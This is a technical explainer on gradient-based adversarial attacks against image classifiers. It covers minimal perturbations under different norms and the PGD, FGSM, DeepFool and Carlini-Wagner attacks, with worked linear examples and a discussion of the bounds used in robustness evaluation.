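# When gradient-based adversarial attacks find the smallest perturbation, by norm and by classifier

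## Smallest adversarial perturbations and the attacks that search for them

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and assigns it a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier assigns a different label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing such examples in image classification. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large image network, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

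Many methods for finding adversarial examples follow the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the classifier's output with respect to each input feature. The gradient describes the classifier at a single point, but the smallest change that alters the label depends on the classifier's behaviour at every point within that distance of the input. So an attack that follows the gradient can change the label and still return a change much larger than necessary. How much larger depends on the shape of the classifier and the norm used to measure the change.

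### Margins and minimal perturbations

Let the input x have d features, each between 0 and 1, like a pixel that runs from black to white. The classifier computes a score f_j(x) for each class j and picks the class with the highest score. In a neural network these scores are the logits, and the softmax function then converts them into probabilities that sum to 1. If y is the correct label, the score margin is

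m(x) = f_y(x) − the highest score among the other classes.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.4 for dog and −0.5 for truck. The margin is the cat score minus the highest other score, which is 0.6 here. The classifier labels the picture correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero.

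A perturbation δ turns an input x into x + δ. The minimal perturbation is the smallest δ, under a given norm, that changes the label while keeping every feature of x + δ in its valid range. Its size is the minimal distance. The requirement that features stay in range, such as pixel values staying between black and white, is the box constraint.

Papers define the smallest adversarial perturbation slightly differently. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, require any label other than the true one, while Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, require any label other than the classifier's original prediction. The two definitions agree on every input the classifier gets right, but on an input it already gets wrong, the minimal distance is zero under the first definition. Carlini and Wagner instead fix a target class in advance. Running a targeted attack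 against every wrong class and keeping the closest result gives an untargeted attack. This takes more computation than a direct untargeted search, but they note that it is often more accurate.

### One perturbation, four sizes

Take an input with four features and two candidate perturbations, one concentrated on two features and one spread over all four.

| Norm | What it measures | (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
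|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed features | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

If both perturbations alter the label, the concentrated one is smaller under L0 and L1, the spread one is smaller under L-infinity, and L2 has them level. There is no "smallest perturbation" until someone names the norm. (L0 is not a true norm. Halving a vector must halve its norm, and halving every change leaves the number of changed features as it was.)

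The four measures differ much more for inputs with a realistic number of features. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, have 3,072 features each. The usual test budgets for them, which Scionis and colleagues also use, are 12 under L1, 0.5 under L2 and 8/255 under L-infinity. A perturbation that moves every feature by the full 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.74 and an L1 size of about 96. It is within the L-infinity budget, but it is about three and a half times the L2 budget and eight times the L1 budget. Carlini and Wagner do not say which measure is best; in their view, no distance metric perfectly matches what people see as similar.

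### Fixed budgets and minimum norms

Cinà and colleagues sort gradient-based attacks into two families. In terms of the margin, their problems are:

- Fixed-budget: make m(x + δ) as low as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the box constraint.
- Minimum-norm: make ‖δ‖ as small as possible, subject to a changed label and the box constraint.

The minimum-norm problem is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label. Gradient descent cannot solve it directly because the label changes abruptly, which leaves no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised c·‖δ‖² plus a loss, a smooth penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label. A large constant c keeps δ small but may leave the label unchanged, while a small c makes a label change more likely but allows a larger δ. They solved the problem repeatedly, adjusting c by a line search, and kept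 the closest example that fooled the network.

The other route is to run a fixed-budget attack many times at different budgets. Let M(ε) be the lowest margin within distance ε of x. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so M(ε) never increases as ε grows, and the minimal distance is the budget at which it crosses zero. Cinà and colleagues search for that crossing in ten runs. They start at a budget of 100 under L0, 10 under L1, 1 under L2 or 1/255 under L-infinity, then double it after a failure and halve it after a success. Once the attack has failed at one budget and succeeded at another, they use the remaining runs for a binary search between the two.

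Suppose the minimal distance is 5/255 under L-infinity. The attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. Six more runs narrow the interval between 4/255 and 8/255 to a width of 1/16 of 1/255. This assumes that the attack succeeds whenever success is possible. If it fails at 6/255, the search treats 6/255 as too small, tests only larger values from then on, and returns an answer at least a fifth too large.

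The method still does well in practice. Cinà and colleagues score each attack against the best result that any of their 102 attack implementations found for each image, with 100% for an attack that always matches it. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, APGD (a fixed-budget attack that adapts its own step size) scored 92.9% with this search, level with the best minimum-norm attack. However, an attack could score 100% even if all the attacks missed a closer adversarial example. Scionis and colleagues later built the search into APGD, so that a single run shrinks the budget after each success and expands it otherwise.

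### How PGD works

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the generic fixed-budget attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied it mainly under L-infinity, where one run goes as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to the input, of a loss that rises as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label.
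3. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move every feature by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: return any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value to that limit, and any feature outside 0 to 1 to the edge of its range.
5. Go back to step 2 until the allotted steps run out, then perhaps begin again from a new random point.

Without the random start, and with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, a pixel at 0.50 whose slope stays positive moves to 0.54, 0.58 and then 0.62, which the projection cuts back to 0.60. A pixel that starts at 0.93 moves to 0.97 and then 1.01, which the box constraint cuts back to 1.00, although the budget alone would allow 1.03. One step of size ε from x is the fast gradient sign method. Under L2, the step usually uses the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection pulls a point outside the ball back to its surface.

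*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that an accurate estimate can take up to thousands of iterations in some cases. A ranking of classifiers can settle well before the distances for individual images do. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compared 200 steps with 500 on 42 image encoders, ranking them by how far their robustness fell relative to a 10-step attack. The order was nearly the same at both step counts (a rank correlation of 0.996). The extra steps mattered more for single images, and the chance that an image that survived 200 steps would fail at 500 differed between groups of images.

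### Local and global minima

PGD raises a loss, which here amounts to lowering the margin. A local minimum of the margin is a point that no small move can improve on, and a global minimum is the lowest point in the whole allowed set. Nothing in PGD distinguishes the two. According to *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023), an idealised PGD with infinitely small steps stops where the gradient is zero, or where the point is on the surface of the ball and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. It can even stop at a saddle point, where moving in some directions would still lower the margin.

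A one-dimensional example shows how following the gradient can miss the smallest perturbation. Suppose x is at 0 and there is no box constraint. To the right, the margin falls slowly and crosses zero at 0.6. To the left, it rises to a small hump at −0.1, then drops and crosses zero at −0.3. An attack that starts at x and follows the gradient moves right and returns a perturbation of 0.6, while the minimal distance is 0.3. The optimality gap, which is the excess over the minimal distance as a percentage of that distance, is 100%. Random starts help. With a budget of 0.5, any start to the left of the hump succeeds, which covers 40% of the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. In thousands of dimensions, the useful share of starting points can be far smaller.

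To test how serious this problem is in trained networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss, though they acknowledged that such points could exist in isolation.

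That is good evidence about the loss at a given budget, but weaker evidence about the minimal distance. At a large budget, an attack needs to find only one point with a negative margin, and there may be many. As the budget shrinks towards the minimal distance, the set of points that fool the classifier shrinks too, and a nearly optimal attack may stop just short of the decision boundary.

### What a success proves, and a failure does not

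The size of any perturbation that changes the label is an upper bound on the minimal distance, however crude the attack that found it. A failed attack proves nothing about the distance, because it may have missed an adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this asymmetry in terms of defences, where an attacker needs only one successful method but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

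An attack that overestimates minimal distances can also overestimate robust accuracy, the usual summary figure. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. Suppose four correctly labelled images have minimal distances of 1, 3, 5 and 9, in units of 1/255. At a budget of 4/255, the robust accuracy is 50%. If an attack finds distances of 1, 6, 7 and 12 instead, the evaluator reports 75%. Barring coding errors, any error from a failed search is an overestimate.

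*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) replaced the gradient with slopes estimated from small random changes to the input. This attack cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10 classifiers, from 75% to under 10%, and that of a denoising defence for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from 75% to zero. A network that Mądry's group had trained on PGD examples stayed close to its original 47%.

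Ruling out smaller perturbations requires a lower bound, a size within which no perturbation can change the label. Proving one usually involves building a set that contains every output the network could produce under the allowed perturbations, along with some it could not. If the margin is positive over this whole set, no allowed perturbation can change the label, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains for networks of ReLUs (units that pass positive values and set negative ones to zero). Otherwise the proof is inconclusive, because the margin may be zero or negative only at outputs the network cannot produce.

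A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and a robustness proof gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds at 5/255 and a proof rules out everything up to 4.5/255, the attack's perturbation is at most about 11% larger than the smallest one. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports both kinds of result for two networks at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Its certificates left at most 12% of inputs possibly vulnerable, and PGD broke 12% of inputs on one network and 10% on the other. About 2% of inputs on the second network therefore had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

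An exact solver can settle the cases that an enclosure method leaves undecided. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) calls an enclosure method sound because it never certifies a false claim, and an exact method both sound and complete because it can also always recognise a true claim of robustness. Completeness takes a lot of computation, so exact answers for trained networks are available only when the solver can finish.

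### When the gradient itself is useless

Local minima are a problem even when the gradient is informative. Attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't point to adversarial examples that exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause this: operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on these effects. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six completely and one partially.

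Zero gradients can arise unintentionally, as *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports for small networks that classify images from voting. The trained models were often so confident that their two output probabilities came out as exactly 1 and 0 in floating-point arithmetic. The gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and so is its sign, so PGD does not move. Using a different loss, computed from the logits, made the attack work again. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found that misleading attack failures were widespread in conventionally trained networks too.

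Several tests can reveal a failing attack. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every input, and raising the limit should never lower the success rate. Athalye and colleagues also list other warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the model's gradients beats one with access, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends at least 10,000 random tries per input for that last check. Passing these tests makes a bad failure less likely, but the norm of the perturbation found is still only an upper bound on the smallest norm that would work.

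### What remains to settle for a given classifier

The gradient gives a slope for every feature, which helps when the norm allows small changes to all of them. Under L0, an attacker has to choose a few features and may change each one drastically, and the slope at the starting point can be a poor guide to which features to change and by how much.

A minimum can be guaranteed when the margin's shape is simple enough for the gradient to determine the smallest perturbation, or when an exact solver finishes. A theorem that covers typical networks might guarantee a small perturbation, but not the smallest.

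A nearest-neighbour rule is a simple classifier that copies the label of the closest stored example. Elementary geometry is enough to describe its boundary, but its label gives an attack no gradient to follow. A gradient attack therefore has to use a differentiable substitute, and the distance it reports as a measure of robustness may depend more on the substitute than on the classifier.

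## Linear classifiers, where the gradient gives the exact minimum

A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so its slope at one point describes it everywhere. With two classes it computes a single score,

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature, and b is a constant. A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. The gradient is w, and the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, known as a hyperplane. For an input that the classifier gets right, |f(x)| is the score margin.

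### The distance formula

A perturbation δ changes the score by exactly w·δ, so it reaches the boundary when w·δ = −f(x). The minimum size of δ depends on the most that a perturbation of norm 1 can change the score. This maximum is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, which is the largest value of w·d over all d of norm 1. L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. The minimal distance follows in three steps.

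1. By the definition of the dual norm, δ changes the score by at most ‖δ‖ · ‖w‖∗. (This is Hölder's inequality.)
2. The score has to change by |f(x)|, so ‖δ‖ is at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖∗.
3. Some direction d attains the maximum in the definition. Moving |f(x)| / ‖w‖∗ along it, or against it if f(x) is positive, lands exactly on the boundary.

The minimal distance is therefore |f(x)| / ‖w‖∗. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives essentially this derivation. At exactly that distance the two classes are tied, and any further step in the same direction, however small, changes the label.

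The best direction also depends on the norm:

- Under L-infinity, every feature moves by the same amount, each in the direction that brings the score towards zero.
- Under L2, each feature moves in proportion to its weight.
- Under L1, only the feature with the largest absolute weight moves. If several tie for largest, any split between them is equally good.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) gets the same distances by growing a ball around x until it touches the hyperplane. The L-infinity ball is a cube, which touches at a corner, where all the features have moved by the same amount. The L1 ball in three dimensions is an octahedron, which touches at a tip, where only one feature has moved. For the norms in between, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a single formula, which it credits to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis. Each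 feature moves in proportion to |w_i| raised to the power q − 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The power is 1 for L2 and 0 for L-infinity. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the movement concentrates on the feature with the largest weight.

The fixed-budget problem has the same solution. According to *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020), the most a perturbation of norm at most ε can reduce the margin is ε‖w‖∗. The lowest achievable margin therefore decreases linearly with ε and reaches zero when ε equals the minimal distance.

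The formula also shows why a linear classifier with many features can be easy to fool. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that if n weights have an average size of m, moving every feature by ε can change the score by εmn. If the number of features doubles while the margin and average weight size stay the same, the L-infinity distance halves.

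### A worked example with three features

Take w = (3, −2, 1), b = 1.4 and x = (0.1, 0.5, 0.5). The score is 0.3 − 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.2, so the attack has to lower it by 1.2. Features 1 and 3 should go down, and feature 2 should go up.

With no limits on the features, the formula gives the distances. The L1 norm of w is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the L-infinity distance is 1.2/6 = 0.2. The L2 norm is √14, or about 3.742, so the L2 distance is about 0.321. The largest weight is 3, so the L1 distance is 1.2/3 = 0.4. The L0 count is 1, as it is for any linear classifier without such limits, because changing one feature with a nonzero weight by a large enough amount reaches the boundary.

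All of these perturbations push feature 1 below zero, which the box constraint forbids. Keeping the features between 0 and 1 limits how much each can contribute:

| Feature | Weight | Room in the useful direction | Largest fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 (down) | 0.3 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.5 (up) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 (down) | 0.5 |

The falls add up to 1.8, which is more than 1.2, so a valid input can still reach the boundary. If they had added up to less than 1.2, no valid input would have changed the label, but the formula that ignores the box would still have returned a distance.

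**L-infinity.** Feature 1 stops after moving 0.1 and contributes 0.3. The other two features each move by t and together contribute 3t, which must equal the remaining 0.9, so t = 0.3.

**L2.** The unconstrained solution moves feature 1 by −0.257, which is outside the box, so we fix that move at −0.1 and solve again for the other two features. Their weights are −2 and 1, so covering the remaining 0.9 takes moves of 0.36 and −0.18, both within the box. The distance is √(0.01 + 0.1296 + 0.0324), or about 0.415. *Path Finding I* (2013), a paper on linear programming, uses the same procedure to optimise a linear function over a ball and a box. It ignores the box, fixes the coordinate that violates it most, and repeats on the rest.

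The smallest L1 perturbation changes the features in order of weight, largest first, because a feature's weight determines how much the score changes per unit of movement. Moving feature 1 by 0.1 changes the score by 0.3. Moving feature 2 by 0.45 provides the other 0.9, so the perturbation has an L1 norm of 0.55.

Under the **L0** norm, the amount each feature moves no longer matters, so a greedy rule finds the smallest perturbation. It ranks the features by the largest fall each can produce and takes them from the top until the total reaches 1.2. Feature 2 gives 1.0, and adding feature 3 brings the total to 1.5, so the minimum is two features. The rule is exact because the contributions add up, and no set of k features can produce a larger total fall than the k with the largest individual falls.

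| Norm | Without a box | Distance | Features kept in [0, 1] | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | (−0.1, 0.3, −0.3) | 0.3 |
| L2 | (−0.257, 0.171, −0.086) | 0.321 | (−0.1, 0.36, −0.18) | 0.415 |
| L1 | (−0.4, 0, 0) | 0.4 | (−0.1, 0.45, 0) | 0.55 |
| L0 | (−0.4, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0.5, −0.2) | 2 |

Feature 1 ranks first under the L1 rule because it has the steepest slope, but last under the L0 rule because it has so little room. For a linear classifier, though not for a neural network, the slopes at the start and the remaining room determine both rankings.

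The box constraint makes the calculation longer but not much harder. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give algorithms for the constrained problems that take on the order of d log d operations for d features, about as many as sorting the features takes.

### When clipping is harmless

Many attacks ignore the features' allowed ranges when taking a step, then clip any feature that falls outside its range. Whether the clipped step is still optimal depends on the norm.

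Under L-infinity, a limit of ε lets each feature move anywhere from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. The box may shorten some of these intervals, but how far one feature moves never affects how far another may move. The clipped sign step therefore gives the lowest possible score, because it moves each feature to the end of its interval that lowers the score most. In the example, a clipped step of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.3, and a clipped step of 0.3 lowers it to zero. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses a similar rule when no point in the box reaches the linear boundary, moving every feature to the end of its range that brings the score closest to zero.

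Under L1, the features share one budget. A one-coordinate step of 0.55 puts the whole budget on feature 1, but clipping reduces the move to 0.1, which leaves a score of 0.9 and 0.45 of the budget unused. This attack would fail at every budget, even though a perturbation of 0.55 is enough, because any extra movement also goes to feature 1 and is clipped. Passing the unused budget to the feature with the next-largest weight fixes this. L1 attacks on neural networks have to deal with the same problem.

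L2 falls between the two. A step of length 0.415 along the gradient leaves a score of about 0.35 after clipping, but a step of length 0.673 clips to (−0.1, 0.36, −0.18), which is the minimal perturbation. Clipping therefore gives the minimum here, as long as the attack measures the perturbation after clipping.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, each class j has its own linear score f_j(x) = w_j·x + b_j. An input in class c changes label as soon as any rival catches up. The boundary with rival j is the hyperplane where f_c and f_j are equal, so the two-class formula applies to the difference between the scores:

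minimal distance = the smallest value, over all rivals j, of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_c − w_j‖∗.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the minimal perturbation geometrically. The region where the classifier outputs class c is a polyhedron, and the minimal perturbation moves x to the nearest face of that polyhedron.

The nearest face need not belong to the runner-up, and it can change with the norm. Rival A, from the example, scores 1.2 below class c and has a weight difference of (3, −2, 1). A second rival, B, scores 1.4 below class c and has a weight difference of (4, 0, 0). Without box constraints, B is 0.35 away under all three norms, while A is 0.2 away under L-infinity, 0.321 under L2 and 0.4 under L1. An L1 attack should therefore target B, even though B has the lower score. With features kept in [0, 1], no perturbation can reach B's face, because feature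 1 can fall by only 0.1, which closes 0.4 of the 1.4 gap.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to attack a nonlinear classifier is to treat it as linear. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the training loss with its linear approximation at x and found the perturbation that maximizes this approximation within an L-infinity bound of ε. The solution is ε times the sign of the loss gradient, and adding it to x in a single step is called the fast gradient sign method.

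The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. The loss decreases as the margin grows, so its gradient has the signs needed to lower the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified digits, and 99% after a step of 0.25.

The sign step can miss the smallest perturbation even on a linear classifier if there are three or more classes. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is then a sum of the directions towards each rival class, weighted by the rivals' probabilities. Suppose two rivals are equally likely, and the true class's weights minus each rival's are (3, −2) and (−2, 3). The weighted sum of these differences is proportional to (1, 1), so the sign step lowers both features by ε. This cuts the true class's lead over each rival by only ε, while a step aimed at one rival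 would cut that lead by 5ε. Finding the exact minimum requires using the gradient of the score difference for each rival separately.

On a curved classifier, the linear prediction of the score also has an error, which is at most K‖δ‖²/2 if the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) shows correspondingly that a one-step attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient, up to terms of order ε². Halving ε halves the predicted increase and roughly quarters the error, so the linear prediction is most reliable for inputs close to the boundary.

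For inputs further away it can fail badly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the fast gradient sign method failed to fool a network on some images, even with a very large ε. That can't happen with a two-class linear classifier that has nonzero weights and no box constraint on its input.

### What the first-order distance is worth on a curved classifier

Dividing |f(x)| by the dual norm of the gradient at x gives a quick estimate of the minimal distance for any differentiable classifier. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) uses this ratio as an approximate lower bound for nonlinear models and notes that the linear expansion used to derive it is exact only for linear ones.

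A valid lower bound must account for how steep the classifier becomes between x and the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko replace the gradient at x with the steepest gradient within a radius R. If the dual norm of the gradient of the score difference is at most G within that radius, no perturbation smaller than both margin/G and R can change the label. One can choose the R that gives the best guarantee. The theorem covers any classifier with continuously differentiable scores, including smooth kernel classifiers. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the minimal distance.

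The first-order estimate, the true minimum distance and the guaranteed lower bound can differ widely. Take two features u and v, no box constraint, and the score f(u, v) = 1 − u − 2v², with the input at (0, 0). The score there is 1 and the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first-order estimate of the L2 distance is 1. This is about 50% too high, because the nearest boundary points, at u = 0.25 and v = ±0.612, are only 0.661 away. The estimate misses them because the slope in v is zero at the input and becomes steep only further out. The bound of Hein and Andriushchenko, with the best choice of R, guarantees that no perturbation smaller than 0.47 changes the label, which is about 30% below the true distance.

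### DeepFool, or repeated linearisation

If one linear step is inaccurate, an attack can take another from the point it reached. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, takes repeated steps this way under L2.

1. At the current point, compute the scores and their gradients.
2. For each rival class, compute the distance to its boundary as if the scores were linear.
3. Take the exact linear step to the nearest of these boundaries.
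4. Stop if the label has changed; otherwise return to step 1.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, to push the point across the boundary instead of leaving it on top.

For another norm, steps 2 and 3 use the corresponding dual norm and direction. With two classes, the procedure is a version of Newton's method, which finds where a function is zero by following its tangent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that fewer than three iterations typically fooled a network.

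The first step of the attack is already the minimal perturbation when the classifier is linear and there is no box constraint on the input. If the decision boundary is curved, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation. The *DeepFool* paper says that its algorithm is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the optimal perturbation, though the perturbations it finds are "believed to be good approximations" of the minimal one.

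In the two-feature example, DeepFool steps from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where the score is exactly zero, and the final multiplication carries the point across the boundary. The resulting perturbation is 1.02, which is 54% larger than necessary. Newton's method succeeds in finding a point on the boundary, but moving along the boundary in either direction from (1, 0) would bring that point closer to the input. DeepFool does not search for such a move.

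Croce and Hein make the same criticism in general terms, that DeepFool is designed to reach the boundary quickly but nothing in it favours staying near the original input. Their attack, FAB, projects both the current point and the original input onto the linearised boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. After each success it steps back towards the original input and continues. FAB also includes the box in the projection, whereas DeepFool, by their account, projects first and clips afterwards. In the example, FAB would still stay on the line v = 0 if it started at the input, because the slope in v is zero everywhere on that line. A random restart, which FAB allows, would move it off the line. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) describes another linearising attack, MarginAttack, which includes the box in the move towards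 the boundary, so this move does not change any locally optimal solution.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool, which linearises the classifier repeatedly, with the fast gradient sign method on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, measuring each perturbation relative to the size of the image. On the four networks tested under both norms, the sign method's average perturbation was about 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's under L2, and about 2 to 3 times as large under L-infinity. The L2 comparison puts the sign method at a disadvantage, because its step solves the linear problem for L-infinity. Both comparisons also used a single ε for the sign method across the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so many images received a larger change than they needed. The slower penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues found L2 perturbations only about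 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's. The experiment did not include an exact solver, so these figures don't show how far any method was from the smallest possible perturbation.

The same researchers also trained a CIFAR-10 network further on fast gradient sign examples and tracked its robustness with both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The sign method exaggerated the effect of the training. It also missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first extra pass through the data.

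### A game in which the gradient attack is optimal

In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Pal and Vidal (2020) prove that no attack can beat a single gradient step on a curved classifier, but their assumptions remove most of the curvature. They set up a game between an attacker and a defender of a two-class classifier. Each adds a perturbation of L2 size at most ε to the input, and they choose at the same time. The defender may choose at random but, unlike the attacker, can't tailor the perturbation to the input. The attacker wins if the label changes under the classifier's linear approximation at the original input.

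In this game, the best attack is the fast gradient method, the L2 counterpart of the sign method, which moves a distance ε along the gradient towards the boundary. The approximation has the same gradient everywhere, so whatever shift the defender adds, this step lowers the margin by the most that any perturbation of size ε can, and it wins whenever any other attack would. Pal and Vidal also find the defender's best reply, which is to draw a shift at random from those that protect the largest share of the data. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

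The theorem shows that the attack is optimal for a fixed budget ε. The attack always uses all of ε, even if the boundary is much closer, so its perturbation may not be minimal. With no defender present, shortening the step to |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient would give the minimal perturbation, but again only for the linear approximation.

The theorem assumes that the boundary is flat within 2ε of each input. To support this, Pal and Vidal reproduce earlier plots of a CIFAR-10 network in which the boundary looks roughly straight near randomly chosen images. They also argue that for ReLU networks the assumption fails only near places where flat pieces of the boundary meet, and that such places have zero volume. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the assumption has to exclude everything within 2ε of those places, and that region has nonzero volume.

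In Pal and Vidal's own experiment, the stronger attack depended on whether they scored the attacks on the linear approximations or on the network itself. They trained a small ReLU network to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST and attacked it without any defence. On the linear approximations, the gradient attack reduced accuracy to 48.3% and PGD only to 85.6%, as the theorem would suggest. On the network, the gradient attack reduced accuracy to 63.0% and PGD to 47.7%. Pal and Vidal explain that PGD follows the gradients of the real network, so it does badly when scored on the linear approximations. For about 15% of the digits, the gradient attack changed the label under the linear approximation but not on the network.

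## L2 and L-infinity in the Carlini and Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner run gradient descent on an objective that combines the size of the perturbation with the network's actual scores rather than a linear approximation. This works well under L2 but fails under L-infinity, for which they had to replace the part of the objective that measures size.

### The L2 attack

The attack fixes a target class t and minimises

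The Carlini and Wagner L2 attack minimizes ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where x is the original input, δ is the perturbation, and c is a positive constant that weights the second term. The function f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class t, or 0 once the logit of t is at least as high as all the others.

Carlini and Wagner multiply the loss f by the constant c, whereas Szegedy and colleagues multiply the distance by it. In the Carlini and Wagner attacks, a small c therefore leaves the label unchanged, and a large c tends to give a larger perturbation. The attacks can also be set to produce a confident error by letting f fall below zero, but the lower limit of f stays at zero when the goal is the smallest perturbation.

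Because f has a floor, a large c doesn't push the solution past the boundary. For the linear classifier with weights (3, −2, 1) and a score of 1.2, with no box constraint and c = 0.1, the objective is lowest at (−0.15, 0.1, −0.05), which still leaves a score of 0.5. For every c above about 0.171, it is lowest at (−0.257, 0.171, −0.086), the exact L2 minimum, because f is flat beyond the boundary.

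On a network, a large c does cause trouble. The first steps then go wherever f falls fastest, whatever the distance, and descent can end in a poor local minimum. In Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew. They therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that changes the label. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the one from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. (That compares values of c with each other, not with the true minimum.)

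Carlini and Wagner chose the loss f after testing seven candidates on MNIST. Three losses that used the softmax probabilities directly failed on 14% to 23% of the digits, even against the easiest target class. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 2.46, compared with 1.94 for the logit difference. Probabilities are hard to optimize because they barely change near the original image and then change abruptly. For one such loss, the constant c had to be around a million for gradient descent to leave the starting point, and a constant that large outweighs the distance term later on. The logits change almost linearly on the way to the adversarial example, so one value of c can suit the whole path.

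To keep pixels in range, the attack optimises a new variable w_i for each pixel and sets

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, and any optimiser can work on w without a projection. Pixels respond less near the edges of this range, and a small change in w_i moves a pixel at 0.99 about 25 times less than one at 0.5. Carlini and Wagner compared the tanh form with two kinds of clipping. The average perturbation size was 1.94 with tanh, 1.95 with clipping after each step, and 2.18 with clipping inside the objective. Clipping inside the objective did worst because a pixel pushed far out of range has zero slope, so descent cannot bring it back.

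To deal with local minima, the attack restarts from random points no further from the image than the best adversarial example found so far. Afterwards it rounds each pixel to one of the 256 values an image file can store. If rounding undoes the label change, the attack adjusts individual pixels until the label changes again.

The size of the attack's improvement over DeepFool is uncertain. Carlini and Wagner reported average L2 sizes on CIFAR-10 of 0.17 for their attack and 0.85 for DeepFool. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues used the same network architecture in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) and found averages of 0.154 and 0.180, respectively. On Inception v3, they found that DeepFool's average was smaller, at 0.38 against 0.47, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. The two groups used different implementations of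 DeepFool, which may explain much of the disagreement.

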